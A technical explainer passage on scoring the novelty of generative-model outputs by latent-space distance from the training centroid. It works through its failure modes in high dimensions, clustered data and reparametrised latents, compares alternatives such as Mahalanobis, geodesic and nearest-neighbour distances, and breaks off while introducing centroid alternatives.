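# Distance from the training centroid in latent space as a measure of novelty

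## What is measured, and why it might indicate novelty

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new items, such as images, melodies or sentences, that resemble the items in its training data. Many of these models represent an item internally as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. Centroid distance scores a new output by its straight-line distance from the training centroid, which is the average position of all the training items. An output close to the centroid counts as ordinary and an output far from it as novel. Novelty here means how much an item differs from a stated reference set, whatever its quality. Researchers use scores of this kind to compare generators, to push them toward unusual outputs, and to flag outputs that may be wrong.

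### Latent space, encoder, decoder, embedding

Latent space is easiest to understand in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models. The encoder turns an item into a short vector, and the decoder turns a vector back into an item. The latent space is the space of these vectors. In *Toward a Neuro-Inspired Creative Decoder*, Das, Quanz and colleagues (2020) trained a VAE on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their encoder reduced each image from 784 pixels to 50 numbers, so every digit became a point in a 50-dimensional space.

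Strictly, the encoder outputs a small cloud and not a point. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, sets out the usual form: for an item $x$ the encoder predicts a mean $m(x)$ and a spread $s(x)$ for each latent coordinate, and training uses random draws

$$z = m(x) + s(x)\odot\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

A study that needs one point per item can use $m(x)$. Training balances two terms. One rewards the decoder for reconstructing $x$ from $z$, and the other penalises the encoder when its cloud differs from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian centred on zero. The penalty matters because new items are generated without the encoder, by drawing a random $z$ from the prior and decoding it. This works only if the prior covers roughly the region where the training items ended up.

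Other generators have latents of a different kind. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a random latent vector into an item in one step, and the standard design has no encoder. A training image therefore has no latent vector until someone searches for one that reproduces it, and the training centroid is undefined until someone has done this for the whole training set. A diffusion model starts from noise and gradually removes it. Its latents are the partly noisy versions of the item. At the noisiest step, a training image is almost pure noise, so its distance from any average contains almost no information about the image. Latent diffusion systems run the same process in a compressed space and then decode the result, an arrangement similar to the VAE's.

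Language models fit this measure least well because they generate text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and no single latent vector represents the whole text. Researchers who want one either pool the model's hidden states (its internal activations at each position) or pass the finished text through a separate model. Either way, the vector that represents the text is called an embedding. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), for instance, embeds each response with an off-the-shelf model and measures novelty as the distance to the closest response that the base model gave to the same prompt. This is a nearest-neighbour distance in the embedding model's space, not in the generator's own latent space. Studies do this often enough that readers have to check which vectors each one measured.

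### The score, and three different centres

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ training items. The training centroid and the score of an output with vector $z$ are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad d(z) = \lVert z - \mu \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j (z_j - \mu_j)^2},$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates.

Suppose a two-dimensional latent space has four training items at $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,7)$. The first coordinates average to 2 and the second to 3, so the centroid is $\mu = (2,3)$. If the model produces output A at $(2,4)$ and output B at $(5,7)$, A differs from the centroid by $(0,1)$ and scores 1. B differs by $(3,4)$ and scores $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so on this measure B is five times as novel as A.

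The choice of $\mu$ is easy to overlook because the formula is so simple. At least three points are called "the centre" of a latent space: the mean of the encoded training data, the mean of the model's prior, and the mean of the model's generated outputs. With a prior centred on zero, the example gives the following results.

| Centre | Position | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
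| Mean of the encoded training data | (2, 3) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean of the prior | (0, 0) | 4.47 | 8.60 |
| Mean of the two outputs | (3.5, 5.5) | 2.12 | 2.12 |

B's lead shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of less than two, and then to nothing. (The tie is a peculiarity of having only two outputs, since two points are always equally far from their midpoint.)

The prior's mean is known without the data, but it may differ from the training centroid. In a VAE the two should be fairly close, because a penalty pulls the encoded items toward the prior, though imperfectly. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that trained models usually show a mismatch between the prior and the average encoded distribution of the training data, with regions that are likely under the prior but from which the decoder received almost no vectors in training. *Demystifying Variational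 Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same "hole problem" and adds that sample quality can suffer when the decoder receives a vector from such a region. Two distributions can share a mean and differ in other ways, so the mismatch does not prove that the centres differ, but it is a reason to compute the training centroid, which takes only one average over the encoded training items.

Measuring distance from the mean of the outputs raises a different problem. If a generator's outputs have drifted away from its training data as a whole, their mean has drifted with them, so a typical output scores low however unlike the training data it is. Such scores measure how unusual an output is compared with the generator's other outputs. A distance-to-centroid metric in engineering design works this way. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) also uses a score of this kind, for AI agents working on machine-learning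 engineering tasks. Its centre is the average embedding of an agent's earlier attempts, so it moves with every new attempt. The score uses cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, so it compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

### Why distance might indicate novelty

The measure is appealing partly because it is simple to compute and use. Computing the centroid $\mu$ takes one pass over the training data. Scoring an output then takes one vector subtraction and a norm, regardless of the training set's size, whereas a nearest-neighbour search has to consult the individual items or an index of them. Nobody has to label examples as novel or not novel. The score is also continuous, so it ranks outputs by degree. Its gradient points directly away from $\mu$ everywhere except at $\mu$ itself, so an optimiser can follow it to increase an output's score.

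A more conceptual argument is that the average is a natural candidate for what is ordinary. If latent coordinates correspond to the ways in which items vary, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, then an item with average values on all of them is unremarkable, and the distance from the centroid combines an item's deviations from those averages.

For VAEs, the way the model is trained offers a possible reason why distance might indicate novelty. *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) detects abnormal cases, including multiple sclerosis lesions, using a model trained only on normal data. Training pulls normal items toward the standard Gaussian but never involves abnormal ones, so these might end up far outside it. However, the training objective doesn't prevent the encoder from placing an unfamiliar item among the familiar ones. The experiments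 support the idea only indirectly. The score was the distance between a scan and the closest scan the decoder could produce, and results were best when the search for that closest scan stayed between −10 and 10 on each latent coordinate. This is consistent with abnormal items lying further out, but it doesn't test latent distance itself, and the centre here is the prior's mean, not the training centroid.

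### Relatives of the score

The practice of rewarding distance comes largely from evolutionary computation, where an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and breeds from those that score best. The score normally measures progress toward a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, threw the goal out. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike earlier ones, and it measures this by the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours,

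$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, b_i),$$

where the neighbours $b_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A high value means that $x$ sits in a sparse region.

Lehman and Stanley's best-known test used simulated robots in a maze. They described a robot's behaviour only by where it ended up. In a hard maze, with dead ends that led close to the exit, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search, which selected robots for closeness to the exit, found one in 3 runs, and random selection in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and goal-directed search about 56,000.

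These striking numbers depend a lot on the choice of space. The space was the robot's end position, two coordinates picked by hand because position is what matters in a maze. Large distances are easy to get in a badly chosen space. For example, Lehman and Stanley point out that if some outer walls are removed, a robot can keep reaching new places outside the maze without encoding anything useful about how to get through it.

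Centroid distance can give a high score to an exact copy of an unusual training item, while distance to the nearest training item gives every copy a 0, as a measure of novelty should. In the example above, a copy of the training item at $(2,7)$ has a centroid distance of 4, four times that of output A, which matches no training item.

Novelty search needed someone to say what counts as behaviour. DeLeNoX (Deep Learning Novelty Explorer), which dates from 2013, replaced the hand-picked description with a learned one. In the version that Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, describe, the system designs spaceships for two-dimensional arcade games, each a black shape on a grid of 49 by 49 pixels. It works in alternating phases:

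1. In the exploration phase, an evolutionary search collects 1,000 spaceships that are as different from one another as it can make them. The novelty formula is Lehman and Stanley's with $k = 20$, but the distance is Euclidean distance between 64 features computed by an autoencoder's encoder.
2. In the transformation phase, a new autoencoder learns to compress those 1,000 ships, and its 64 features define distance for the next exploration phase.

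The measure of novelty therefore changes with each iteration. A shape that is far from its neighbours under one encoder may be close to them under the next. Liapis and colleagues ran six such iterations and compared them with a run that kept the initial features throughout. Those features mostly detected diagonal edges, because the first ships were simple V shapes, and the ships that evolved under them stayed much simpler than those in the retrained run. In the last three iterations, however, each new set of features no longer fitted the following ships as expected, possibly because the shapes had become too complex for 64 features to capture. Later work adapted the approach to variational autoencoders, robot behaviours and Super Mario levels, according to *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022).

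A third related measure has the most similar name. In *Distance in Latent Space as Novelty Measure*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) wanted to reduce the cost of labelling, which is often the expensive part of building a dataset. They assumed that two dissimilar examples are more useful for training than two similar ones. They placed unlabelled items in an autoencoder's latent space and chose which to label by furthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the item furthest from those already chosen. Models trained on these selections predicted an object's orientation better than models trained on random selections of the same size, until the selections included all the data. Philipsen and Moeslund call the results preliminary. Their method selects real data by pairwise distance and uses neither a centroid nor generated output, so the paper offers less support for scoring creative work than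 its title might suggest.

Novelty search and DeLeNoX also measure distance to neighbours, so their successes are not evidence that distance from an average indicates novelty.

### New to whom, and good for what

*DeepCreativity* (2022) gives the common definition of novelty, which is how much an artefact differs from known artefacts in its class. This depends on who the artefacts are known to. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from design research, in which an idea has psychological novelty if it is new to the person who had it, and historical novelty if it has never appeared before. If we treat a generative model as the designer and its training set as everything the designer has seen, then distance from the training data can estimate psychological novelty. Historical novelty is much harder to estimate because no dataset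 contains every design anyone has thought of. For example, if a model trained only on pop songs produced a fugue, the form would be new to the model but not historically novel, since fugues are about four centuries old.

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) proposes to move from measuring novelty for the maker to measuring novelty in general by replacing the system's training music with a broader corpus of known works as the reference set. The formula remains the average or minimum cosine distance to the pieces in the set. This is sensible, but it still measures novelty relative to a corpus, and an output will look original if the works it resembles are missing from that corpus. Distance from the training centroid can indicate at most novelty for the maker.

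Value, meaning whether an item is valid, correct or useful for its purpose, is another separate property. Das and colleagues treat creativity as the combination of novelty and value, and their questionnaire let people mark a generated image as "novel but not creative". They also warn that likelihood and distance metrics are of limited use when the goal is meaningful novelty and not noise. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) rates an image as novel if its embedding lies where a density model finds few others, and describes this as statistical atypicality, which need not have aesthetic or semantic value.

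Small distances don't indicate value any more reliably than large ones do. Regenwetter and colleagues show two bicycle frames that most distance metrics would rate as the most similar pair among thousands. But one has a break in its geometry, and their deflections under the same load differ by more than a factor of 100.

Some systems therefore check for value separately. DeLeNoX accepts a spaceship only if it has no disconnected pixels and fills at least half the height and width of the image, a rough stand-in for being usable in a game. *An Information Theoretic Framework for Graph Novelty Generation via Latent Mixture Modeling* (2026) models the encoded data as a mixture of clusters. Its method accepts a new sample only if it fits none of the existing clusters and passes a reliability test, meant to exclude samples from a distribution too unlike the original. Centroid distance includes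 no such second test, so a brilliant design and a corrupted file can have the same score. One proposal complicates this further by treating some hallucinations (false or impossible outputs) as discoveries.

Someone who reads a large centroid distance as a sign of novelty may thus be making any of three claims:

- **Rarity.** Outputs far from the centroid resemble few items in the training data. This is a statistical claim, and one can check it against nearest-neighbour distances or an estimate of density.
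- **Perceived novelty.** People who know the kind of item in question find distant outputs more unusual. Only human judgements can settle this.
- **Value.** Distant outputs are more likely to be good, or at least remain good often enough to be worth seeking out. Here one has to test the outputs themselves: synthesise the molecule, load the bicycle frame, run the code.

An image can be rare, look unusual, or be wanted, and none of these implies another. For example, a picture of television static is rare in almost any collection of photographs. Some viewers would call it unusual and others would call it broken, but hardly anyone would want it.

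## What geometry implies for distance from a single centre

Whether outputs far from the centroid really are rare depends on how the training items lie around their average. For one arrangement the answer is a clean yes. Suppose the latent vectors of the training items follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. At a point $z$ whose distance from the mean is $r$, the log density is

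$$\log p(z) = C - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where the constant $C$ is the same for every point. Nothing about $z$ matters except $r$, so the output further from the mean always lies where the density of training items is lower. Moving from $r=\sigma$ to $r=3\sigma$ lowers the log density by 4, which means that training items are about 55 times sparser there.

This case has some practical relevance because VAE training pushes the encoded data toward this kind of distribution. But the guarantee holds only if the data form a single Gaussian cluster that is equally wide in all directions. Even then, low density is a poor guide to what is unusual when the latent space has many dimensions.

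### In high dimensions, ordinary samples are far from the centre

Density is probability per unit of volume. The chance of finding a sample at a distance of about $r$ therefore also depends on the volume at that distance, which grows as $r^{D-1}$ in $D$ dimensions. With $D=512$ and $\sigma=1$, the growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until $r$ reaches about 22.6.

For a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions, the squared distance from the mean is a sum of $D$ squared standard normal variables, so it has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{D}$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever the dimension. In 512 dimensions, about 95% of samples lie between 21.2 and 24.0 from the mean. They form a thin shell with almost no samples inside it, even though the density at the centre is $e^{256}$ times the density at a typical sample.

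This squeezes the score into a narrow range. A sample at distance 24 is almost three standard deviations further out than one at 22, yet its score is only 9% higher. More seriously, a low score no longer means that a point is ordinary. The midpoint of two independent samples has half the variance of a sample in each coordinate, so it lies about $\sqrt{512/2}=16$ from the centre. If a lower score meant a more ordinary point, the midpoint would be more ordinary than either sample, but it is more than nine standard deviations closer to the centre than samples normally are. The average of $n$ samples lies at about $\sqrt{512/n}$, so the centroid of a large training set is one of the least typical points in the space.

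Real generators can fail at such points. *Linear Combinations of Gaussian Latents in Generative Models* (Bodin, Ek and Moss, 2024) reports this failure in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, two image generators that can turn a Gaussian noise vector into an image deterministically. The mean of the noise distribution has a far higher likelihood than any realistic sample, but neither model produced a plausible image from it.

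Another experiment by Bodin and colleagues counts against fixing the measure by scoring how far an output's distance departs from the typical radius in either direction. When they rescaled random noise vectors to the most likely length, the images stayed realistic. When they built a vector of the same length whose coordinates were all equal, generation failed. They conclude that a latent vector has to resemble a Gaussian sample in many respects, not only in length. They propose checking this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the vector's coordinate values with a normal distribution.

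They then applied the test to latents obtained by running the diffusion model backwards on 200 real photographs. Many latents that reproduced their photograph well still failed the test, and blends of these latents tended to give worse images. A latent vector can thus decode to a good picture and still be an unusual input for the model, and measuring its length may not detect this.

Bodin and colleagues rescale averaged vectors so that they have the distribution of a sample. With a standard Gaussian, this multiplies a midpoint by $\sqrt{2}$, which raises its distance from the origin from 16 back to 22.6. The "centroid" of three images computed this way gives a more realistic image than other methods do, but it lies on the shell with the samples, so it is no longer a centre from which to measure novelty.

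How much of this carries over to VAEs depends on the dimension of the latent space. In two dimensions, samples from the prior do not concentrate in a distinct shell. In the 50-dimensional latent space of the digit model by Das and colleagues, they lie about 7.1 from the prior's mean, give or take 0.7. However, the failures at the mean come from diffusion and flow-matching models, and a VAE decoder may well produce a bland but acceptable item there.

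### Clusters and rings

Training data often fall into groups, and then the centroid may lie where there are no data. For example, two tight clusters of equal size around $(-5,0)$ and $(5,0)$ have their centroid at the origin. An output at the origin resembles nothing in the training data, but it scores 0, the lowest possible value, and so ranks as less novel than ordinary members of either cluster, which score about 5. An output at $(0,5)$ also scores 5, although it is about 7.1 from the nearest cluster centre.

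If the training items are spread evenly around a circle of radius 5 centred on the origin, every one of them has a centroid distance of 5. Outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ are both 5 away from the closest training item, so they are equally novel by nearest-neighbour distance, but their centroid distances are 0 and 10. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian are arranged in roughly this way, in a shell around the centre.

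When the data form clusters, one can give each cluster its own centre and measure distance from the closest one, but this requires knowing how many clusters there are. The ring would need many centres along the circle, and with enough of them the measure becomes nearest-neighbour distance. Gaps between clusters matter in practice because diffusion models sometimes produce outputs in them.

### Unequal spread and Mahalanobis distance

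Even a single Gaussian cluster causes trouble if it is longer in one direction than another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each coordinate varies in the training data and how pairs of coordinates vary together. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation before combining the results. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 and 1 and the centroid is at the origin.

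| Output | Centroid distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| P at (6, 0) | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Q at (0, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Training items are about 44 times sparser around Q than around P, yet by centroid distance P is twice as novel as Q. P lies in a direction in which training items vary a lot, and many of them are as far from the centroid as P is. Mahalanobis distance, $d_M$, orders the two points correctly because the log density of any Gaussian is a constant minus $d_M^2/2$.

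The correction requires estimating $\Sigma$, which has 131,328 distinct entries in 512 dimensions, and the estimate has no inverse unless there are more training items than dimensions. The correction also gives a large weight to directions with little variance, whether or not they are meaningful. If a decoder ignores one latent coordinate, the encoder may give every training item almost the same value for it. An output that differs in this coordinate then has a very large Mahalanobis distance, even though the difference doesn't change the decoded item.

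Rescaling also does not help when no training data lie near the centroid. The origin, which lies between the two clusters, still scores 0. On the ring, the spread is equal in all directions, so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance divided by a constant.

### Why a near copy can score high

A short piece of algebra explains why centroid distance can give a copy of a training item a high score, and why no amount of training data changes this. For each training vector $z_i$, write

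$$z - z_i = (z-\mu) - (z_i-\mu).$$

Squaring the length of both sides and averaging over the $n$ training items gives three terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \lVert z-z_i\rVert^2 = \lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 \;-\; 2\,(z-\mu)\cdot\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\mu) \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}_{\text{mean squared distance to all items}} = \underbrace{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{squared centroid distance}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2}_{\text{training variance}} .$$

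Ranking outputs by centroid distance gives the same order as ranking them by mean squared distance to the whole training set, because that mean equals the squared centroid distance plus the training variance, which is the same for every output.

In the earlier example, the training items at $(1,2)$, $(3,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,7)$ have centroid $(2,3)$ and variance 6. An exact copy of the item at $(2,7)$ and a new output at $(2,-1)$ are both at distance 4 from the centroid, so by the identity both have a mean squared distance of $16+6=22$ from the training items. The individual squared distances are 26, 26, 36 and 0 for the copy, and 10, 10, 4 and 64 for the new output. The 0 shows that the first output is a copy, but the mean is the same for both outputs and so cannot distinguish them.

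The same thing happens on the high-dimensional shell. With 512 dimensions and unit variance in each, a typical output's squared distance from the centroid is about 512, and so is the total training variance. The root mean squared distance from the output to the training items is therefore about $\sqrt{512+512}=32$, whether the output is a copy or an original.

The identity is also useful because it lets someone rank outputs by their average dissimilarity to a collection using only the centroid. The same is true of average cosine distance, which for vectors of length one equals $1 - z\cdot\mu$ and so depends on the collection only through its mean.

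### The same generator with different coordinates

So far the positions of the points have been taken as given. A trained generator does not determine them uniquely.

Suppose a decoder $g$ has a two-dimensional latent space with the centroid at the origin. Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every latent vector by ten and change the decoder so that it first divides that coordinate by ten. The system still produces the same items with the same probabilities. But an output at $(3,0)$ stays there, while an output at $(0,1)$ moves to $(0,10)$. Their distances from the centroid change from 3 and 1 to 3 and 10, which reverses their novelty ranking.

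Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by this manipulation because the covariance matrix stretches along with the data, but other manipulations can change it. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) treats the general case, in which a smooth, reversible map $A$ moves all the latents and the decoder first undoes $A$. Any given dataset has the same probability under the original and altered models, so no amount of data can determine which coordinates are right.

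A VAE's standard Gaussian prior constrains the scale of the latent space, because training penalises an encoder that stretches an axis. This answers the tenfold example. In probabilistic principal component analysis, a simple model with a linear decoder, the prior is enough to fix all centroid distances, because the only remaining freedom is to rotate the latent space, which moves the centroid and the data together. The prior is not enough with a deep decoder, because a nonlinear map can swirl points around an off-centre location, moving individual points toward the mean or away from it while the overall distribution stays Gaussian.

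Syrota and colleagues show that Euclidean latent distances are uniquely determined only if the decoder's outputs form a surface without curvature and the latent coordinates are scaled to match it. When they repeatedly trained models from scratch on the same gene-activity data from cells, the models found similar clusters each time, but the distances between cell types changed considerably from one run to the next. They did not measure centroid distance. However, every centroid distance can be computed from pairwise distances using the variance identity, so centroid distances will generally change too, though averaging may reduce the effect.

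### Measuring distance through the decoder

If relabelling the latents leaves the outputs alone, it makes sense to measure distances by what happens to the outputs. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, developed this idea for VAEs. Their tool is the decoder's Jacobian $J(z)$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, which gives the rate at which each output value (a pixel, say) changes with each latent coordinate. For a very small step $\Delta z$ and a decoder $f$,

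$$\lVert f(z+\Delta z) - f(z)\rVert^2 \approx \Delta z^{\mathsf T}\, J(z)^{\mathsf T} J(z)\, \Delta z .$$

The matrix $J^{\mathsf T}J$ works like the $\Sigma^{-1}$ in Mahalanobis distance, except that it comes from the decoder and varies across the latent space. Adding up the lengths of the small steps along a path gives the path's length. The distance between two latents is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic.

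This removes the problem with the stretched axis. A step along that axis is now ten times as long, but the new decoder responds to it a tenth as strongly, so the two factors cancel. Syrota and colleagues prove that the same holds for every relabelling of the general kind, provided that the decoder never sends two latents to the same output and meets some technical conditions. To test this, they trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test items in each. Geodesic distances varied less between models than Euclidean ones. This was true both for a small model of handwritten digits that met all the conditions and for a VAE trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, whose decoder may send two latents to the same output.

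Arvanitidis and colleagues tested whether geodesic distances were more meaningful than Euclidean ones. They trained VAEs on three sets of three digits and grouped the latents with k-means clustering. Agreement with the true digits (the F-measure, where 100% is perfect) was 78%, 78% and 65% with Euclidean distance, and 94%, 90% and 81% with geodesic distance. These large gains suggest that Euclidean latent distance misses much of what makes two digits alike, but the experiment did not test novelty directly.

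A novelty measure depends on how the distance behaves away from the training data. A VAE decoder can output a level of uncertainty along with each item, and Arvanitidis and colleagues add a term to the metric that makes paths through uncertain regions longer. This works only if the decoder outputs high uncertainty where there is no training data. They found that standard networks did so only sometimes, because nothing in training constrains the estimate there, so they had to substitute a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training latents. Without such a fix, the distance is least reliable in the regions where novel outputs would be.

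Using geodesic distance does not fix the problems of measuring from a single centre. The counterpart of the average is then the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest mean squared geodesic distance to the data. Syrota and colleagues note that there may be more than one. If the decoder's outputs form a ring with the data spread evenly around it, every point on the ring is a Fréchet mean. If the data form two tight clusters of equal size, the point halfway along the path between them has a smaller mean squared distance than a point in either cluster, so the centre is again in the gap and an output there again scores 0.

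Geodesic distances are also hard to compute, because each one requires solving an optimisation problem or a system of differential equations and recomputing the Jacobian along the way. Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026), in *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, did not have enough memory to compute geodesics under this metric. They instead used an approximation that computes the Jacobian at a fixed set of points and blends the results. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) describes finding all the Jacobian's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) as intractable in high-dimensional latent spaces, and estimates only the largest.

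Other methods need less computation. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, replace the continuous path with a chain of points $z_0,\dots,z_T$, decode each one and adjust the chain to minimise the sum of $\lVert g(z_{i+1})-g(z_i)\rVert^2$. This avoids second derivatives and matrix inverses. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) also approximates the squared geodesic distance by the squared distance between decoded points. The approximation works for short steps, but over a long step the straight line between two decoded items may pass through combinations of pixels that the decoder cannot produce.

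Shao and colleagues also report the best evidence that all this may be unnecessary. In their VAEs for CelebA and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the surface of outputs had surprisingly little curvature, and straight lines in latent space came close to geodesics. This supports blending images by moving in a straight line, but it gives less support to scoring novelty by straight-line distance, because the tenfold stretch creates no curvature and keeps straight lines straight, yet still reverses the ranking. The CelebA experiment of Syrota and colleagues fits this reading, since images along straight lines and geodesics looked highly similar, but the geodesic distances were still markedly more stable.

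A different approach is to train the model so that Euclidean distance is appropriate. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the decoder of a gene-activity model toward a flat and uniform geometry. Computing distances after training then takes little compute, but the penalty restricts the forms the decoder can take.

Finally, all of these methods need a way to compare outputs. Most use Euclidean distance between raw outputs, even though, as Blanchard and Allassonnière point out, this is generally the wrong way to compare images. Moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe's width changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes the picture. Syrota and colleagues reply that the method applies the comparison only over tiny steps, and that choosing a metric openly is better than inheriting an arbitrary one from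 the latent space. Both points seem fair, but the novelty scores will still depend on the metric chosen.

### Novelty as a minimum distance from everything seen

A more radical response is to give up the centre. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *On Generation in Metric Spaces*, define an output as novel if it lies more than a threshold $\varepsilon_g$ from every item seen so far:

$$\min_i \rho(z, z_i) > \varepsilon_g ,$$

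where $\rho$ is whatever distance one has chosen. They motivate the threshold by noting that changing one pixel need not make a genuinely new image. Protein designers already work this way, since they often count a structure as new only if its closest match in the training data falls below a set similarity. A copy fails this test immediately, and an output midway between two clusters passes it.

Li and colleagues study the definition through a game. An opponent secretly picks a set of valid items from a known collection of sets and reveals members of it one by one. The generator must eventually produce only outputs that are novel and belong to the secret set. The collection is *uniformly generatable* if the generator can guarantee success once the revealed items reach a certain spread that is the same for every secret set, and *non-uniformly generatable* if the required spread may differ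 from set to set.

Their main positive result is that, in finite-dimensional spaces, whether a collection is generatable in either of these senses does not depend on the threshold. Nor does it depend on which of two distances is used, as long as the two agree up to constant factors. The tenfold stretch meets this condition, so it cannot change whether some generator can succeed, but it can change whether a particular output counts as novel. For example, with one seen item at the origin and a threshold of 2, the output at $(0,1)$ is not novel before the stretch but is novel after it.

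The theorem also assumes that valid items extend without limit, so that new ones never run out. Images of a fixed size with a bounded range of pixel values don't satisfy this. Only finitely many of them can be more than $\varepsilon_g$ apart, so an opponent with enough time could exhaust them.

Generation in the limit is a weaker goal. The generator only has to succeed eventually, provided that the opponent's examples come within a distance $\varepsilon_a$ of every valid item. Whether it can succeed may change abruptly with $\varepsilon_a$, even on the number line. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, each secret set contains all the powers of some odd prime $p$, all those powers minus one, and an arbitrary selection of even numbers. If $\varepsilon_a$ is below 1, the opponent has to reveal every member, including a power of $p$. The generator can then produce larger powers forever. At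 $\varepsilon_a = 1$, the opponent can show only the powers minus one. These are even, so they could also belong to the arbitrary selection, and no generator can succeed for every secret set.

With infinitely many dimensions, the choice of distance can determine whether a collection is generatable. Li and colleagues build a collection in which each valid set includes the origin and endless chains of points, each point on its own axis. If a set has a point on axis $k$, it has points equally far from the origin on axes $2k$, $4k$, $8k$ and so on. A generator that sees one point can output a later one in the chain, which is far from everything the opponent has revealed. Halving all distances along the even-numbered axes moves these later points closer to the origin, since they all lie on such axes. For any threshold in the range considered, some chains then have later points within that threshold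 of the origin, and those points stop counting as novel once the opponent has revealed the origin. No distance changes by more than a factor of two, but the collection goes from uniformly generatable to not even non-uniformly generatable.

Actual latent spaces have finitely many dimensions, so this example does not apply to them directly. The finite-dimensional guarantee may still be of little practical use when there are many dimensions. Under the proof, halving the scale used to measure the examples' spread could multiply the required spread by up to the number of half-sized balls needed to cover a ball, which is at least $2^{512}$ in 512 dimensions.

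## What changes with the reference point or the embedding

In one small experiment, swapping the reference point was enough to change which of two generators looked more novel. Regenwetter and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on artificial data in two dimensions, where the points form six separate clusters. They then scored the same outputs with several metrics. These are the results, with distances averaged over each model's outputs:

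| Metric | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | 1.120 | 1.391 |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Distance to the nearest other output | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Area of the convex hull | 5.651 | 7.173 |

The GAN's outputs are about 24% more novel than the VAE's when measured by distance to the training centroid, but the VAE's are more than twice as novel as the GAN's when measured by distance to the nearest training point.

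This happens because the GAN's outputs stay close to the training data but together span a wider area, as measured by their convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them all). The VAE's outputs are more spaced out, and some land in the gaps between clusters, including the middle of the space. An output in the middle can be unlike every training point and still lower the average distance to the centroid.

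Centroid distance can rate a model that only copies its training data as more novel than one that also produces new outputs. Suppose six training points form a regular hexagon, each at distance 1 from the centroid. A model that only copies them has an average centroid distance of 1 and an average nearest-neighbour distance of 0. If another model puts half its outputs on the training points and half at the centroid, both averages are 0.5.

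The centroid in this experiment is the mean of each model's own outputs, not of the training data. The average squared distance from that centroid is the variance of the outputs, so the metric measures how spread out they are. Regenwetter and colleagues list distance to centroid as a novelty metric, but in discussing the results they group it with the convex hull as a measure of spread. They also warn that averaged novelty scores are easy to confuse with diversity.

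Using the training centroid would probably not have reversed the result. Moving the centre away from the outputs' mean raises their average squared distance by the square of the shift (the variance identity). If we treat the published averages as root-mean-square distances, which is only roughly right, the VAE would overtake the GAN only if the mean of its outputs lay at least 0.82 from the training centroid. An offset that large would be surprising, given that the average training point had a VAE output within 0.09 of it.

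It is less clear that the VAE should rank higher. The paper also uses distance to the nearest training point as a measure of realism, where lower is better, so the same two numbers favor the GAN. Whether the VAE's outputs in the gaps are inventions or mistakes depends on what the data represent, and these artificial clusters don't represent anything. Regenwetter and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not especially good, and they caution that such results may not carry over to other data or architectures. The experiment shows that the ranking can reverse, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

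They also warn that distance to centroid may assume the data is convex, meaning that anything between two ordinary items is also ordinary. A torus breaks this assumption in the same way as the ring described earlier.

### Alternatives to the centroid

Several alternatives keep the same vectors and replace only the centroid. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the training items, whereas the mean has the smallest total squared distance:

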